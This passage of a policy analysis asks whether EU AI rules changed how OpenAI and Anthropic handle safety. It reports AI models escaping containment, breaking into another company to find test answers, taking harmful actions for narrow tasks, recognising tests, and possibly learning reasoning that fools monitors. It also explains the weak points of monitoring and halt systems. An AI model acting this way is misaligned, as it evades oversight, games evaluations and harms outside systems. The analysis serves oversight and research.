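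OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI also monitors all internal uses in which models have tools. The company had learned from the Hugging Face breach that isolated environments alone couldn't contain its most capable models.

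The table sorts these measures by the kind of work they involve. The last column gives OpenAI's stated reason for each measure or the event that came just before it.

| When | Measure | Kind of work | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | A framework that matches its practices to the law | Records | EU and California rules |
| August | Tighter isolation, network access and permissions | Operational safeguard | The Hugging Face breach and rising capability |
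| August | More monitoring of models' reasoning | Operational safeguard, with some research | The same two developments |
| August | More alignment research | Research | The same two developments |
| September | Guidelines for safety cases during training | Records that may require experiments | Rising capability, after a second escape |
| November | Training without live internet access and a fast way to stop it | Operational safeguard | The summer's breach and the September escape |

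Only the May framework clearly followed from a law. Most of the other measures are operational safeguards, which limit the damage a misaligned model can do but don't make it behave better. Cutting off a model's internet access takes engineering, but it doesn't explain why a model broke into another company to look for test answers.

One of the November measures does produce new knowledge. OpenAI has its strongest models continually test the containment, so its engineers can learn about a weakness before a model exploits it. The 35-second limit is counted from when somebody orders a halt, so it leaves out the time taken to notice a problem. It would have been of little use in the July attack, because Hugging Face had stopped that attack before anyone at OpenAI knew about it.

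OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) describes the company's measurement methods. OpenAI uses fixed tests, monitors models during training and use, and has auditors try to bring out bad behaviour. The paper also explains where each method falls short, such as when a model recognises that it is being tested. This is useful to other researchers, but the paper would have been more useful to outsiders trying to judge the law's effect if it had included the date OpenAI began using each method.

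### How Anthropic found a fourth incident

The three breaches Anthropic disclosed in July happened during cybersecurity tests, in a partner's environment that a setup mistake had connected to the open internet.

In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed a failure of operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both alignment problems in earlier system cards, but models with those tendencies still reached real systems.

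The search for further incidents better illustrates how a request for records can lead to a discovery. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, but missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed the gap in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, and found a fourth incident from January.

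Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, with no others of similar or worse severity. Claude could miss the same problems that the related models it was reviewing miss, so an independent check would still be useful.

A clerical task exposed the gap, but someone outside the company was going to read the result. Anthropic itself had planned METR's review. The AI Office made its formal requests about the escapes in October, after Anthropic had published its findings, so those requests can't have caused the search. Officials might have encouraged it in an earlier conversation that outsiders wouldn't know about.

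### Whether a long report supports its conclusion

Anthropic also publishes long reports that argue its models pose little risk of catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) was the first, and its stated purpose was to practice for obligations that might arise under the company's own Responsible Scaling Policy. Its authors may also have expected the practice to be useful for regulators, since by then Anthropic had signed the EU's Code and California had enacted SB 53.

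Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) had grown to 186 pages by August 2026. Its section on misalignment makes eight claims, including that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment across many situations is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from less general misalignment. Anthropic supports the claim about unnoticed misalignment with its experience of earlier models, deliberately adversarial training experiments, details of how it trained the new models, and its alignment tests. It considers some of this evidence weaker than the rest.

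Combining several imperfect pieces of evidence is reasonable if they would fail for different reasons. Suppose a report relies on three checks, each of which would wrongly clear 30% of dangerously misaligned models. If the checks fail independently, all three would clear only 2.7% of them. But if they all fail because the model recognises it is being tested, all three would clear 30%, the same as one check alone. Anthropic lists this danger among the report's limitations, saying that awareness of tests may be more common than it believes.

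METR's reviews are the best public evidence on whether the argument holds. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on alignment training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

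METR accepted the conclusion but not much of the argument for it. This reassurance weakens with each more capable model, and the developer then needs the evidence about alignment that METR found inadequate. A regulator who checked only that a report existed and that its conclusion was plausible would have missed this problem.

This review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review. It removed nothing, and the conclusions didn't change before publication.

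METR (2026) had already objected, in a May review, that the February report's section on the risk that models could automate AI research didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review that accounted for changes Anthropic planned to make. Outside criticism had at least improved the document, but that doesn't show whether anyone ran a new experiment.

For the August report's section on the same risk, METR had much better access, including extensive private data. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A second opinion like this is valuable because developers otherwise interpret their own thresholds.

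But readers can't fully check that opinion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where the removed evidence mattered. If a rule gave a regulator the full version in confidence, rivals still wouldn't see the evidence, but METR would no longer be its only outside reader.

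A long report can still be valuable for what its writers admit. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists several admissions, including that unmonitored agents had access to sensitive resources and that grading during training had put considerable pressure on models' written reasoning. If training rewards reasoning that looks good, a model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning while doing something else, which makes a monitor that reads the reasoning less useful. Outside researchers can investigate this problem only if the company discloses the pressure.

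### Two alignment studies with measured results

Some of what developers publish is alignment research. In May 2026, Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic reported experiments on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. After they trained a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on one test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AIs behaving well also helped.

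Researchers trained a model directly on cases like those in a test. Its score on that test improved, but its results on separate audits didn't. The experiment shows how a developer could meet a legal duty tied to one known test without improving the model's results on other assessments.

In August, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, in which AI agents worked as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and flattery, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. If this carries over to larger models, a regulator could reasonably expect quick progress on any failure that can be measured, though much of the remaining difficulty would be in failures that can't be measured yet.

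No AI law specifically required either experiment, and both would make commercial sense for a company with no regulator, since customers want a model that doesn't deceive or flatter them. Regulation may still have influenced them. A company may fund such work partly because it expects officials to ask about deception, and it wouldn't normally say so in a scientific paper.

### Developers that signed the Code and developers that didn't

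Public evidence shows no clear divide between the Code's signatories and other developers, though one might be expected if the Code had a strong effect. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside developers, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Meta had not signed the Code, and xAI, which had signed its safety chapter, did not take part.

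The Future of Life Institute's finding about weakened promises to pause development also applies to both groups, covering Meta and three developers that signed the Code or whose parent company did.

Transparency scores are just as mixed. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, gave Anthropic 46 points out of 100 and OpenAI 35. Mistral signed the whole Code but scored 18, below Meta's 31, and xAI scored 14. The index measures how much a company discloses, so a developer could score well by describing weak safety work in detail. The scores came out in December 2025, eight months before the AI Office could enforce anything.

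### Why the comparison can't isolate the law

Even a clear gap between signatories and other developers would be hard to interpret. Companies chose whether to sign, and a developer that already did most of what the Code calls for had less to lose by signing. The Act also binds developers of the most capable models whether or not they sign, so comparing the two groups measures, at best, the effect of signing, and misses any effect the law has on both.

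Suppose, hypothetically, that signatories ran 20 alignment tests on each new model in 2025 and 32 in 2026, while other developers went from 8 to 14. Signatories added 12 tests and the others added 6. Crediting the Code with the difference of 6 could be far from its actual effect.

| Reason for the extra tests | Signatories | Other developers |
|---|---|---|
| More capable models and customer demand | 2 | 2 |
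| Serious incidents | 5 | 0 |
| The law | 5 | 4 |
| Total increase | 12 | 6 |

If these were the true causes, incidents would account for 5 of the 6 tests in the gap. The law would have added 5 tests at each signatory and 4 at each of the others, but the comparison would show only the difference of 1. A researcher who sees only the totals can't tell this case from one in which the law did nothing.

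Dates are little help in working out why a developer does alignment research. The breach of Hugging Face, the start of the AI Office's powers and the first signs of Astra's cyber abilities all came in the weeks before OpenAI announced its new safeguards. Any of these could have led to more alignment research, and the prospect of explaining the breach to a regulator may have made that research seem more urgent.

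The reasons companies give for their safety work are mostly incidents and more capable models. These accounts probably understate the law's effect, because a developer looks more responsible saying that it learned from a failure than saying that a regulator made it act. OpenAI also plans to develop safety standards with other leading developers "with or without government support". It may well mean this, but developers have weakened voluntary promises before when keeping them became expensive.

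Internal records would be much better evidence of the law's effect than published policies. For example, an email might show that a manager turned down a sabotage test in March, then approved it in June because staff needed the result for the EU model report. The AI Office can demand such records, while outside researchers depend on companies to publish them.
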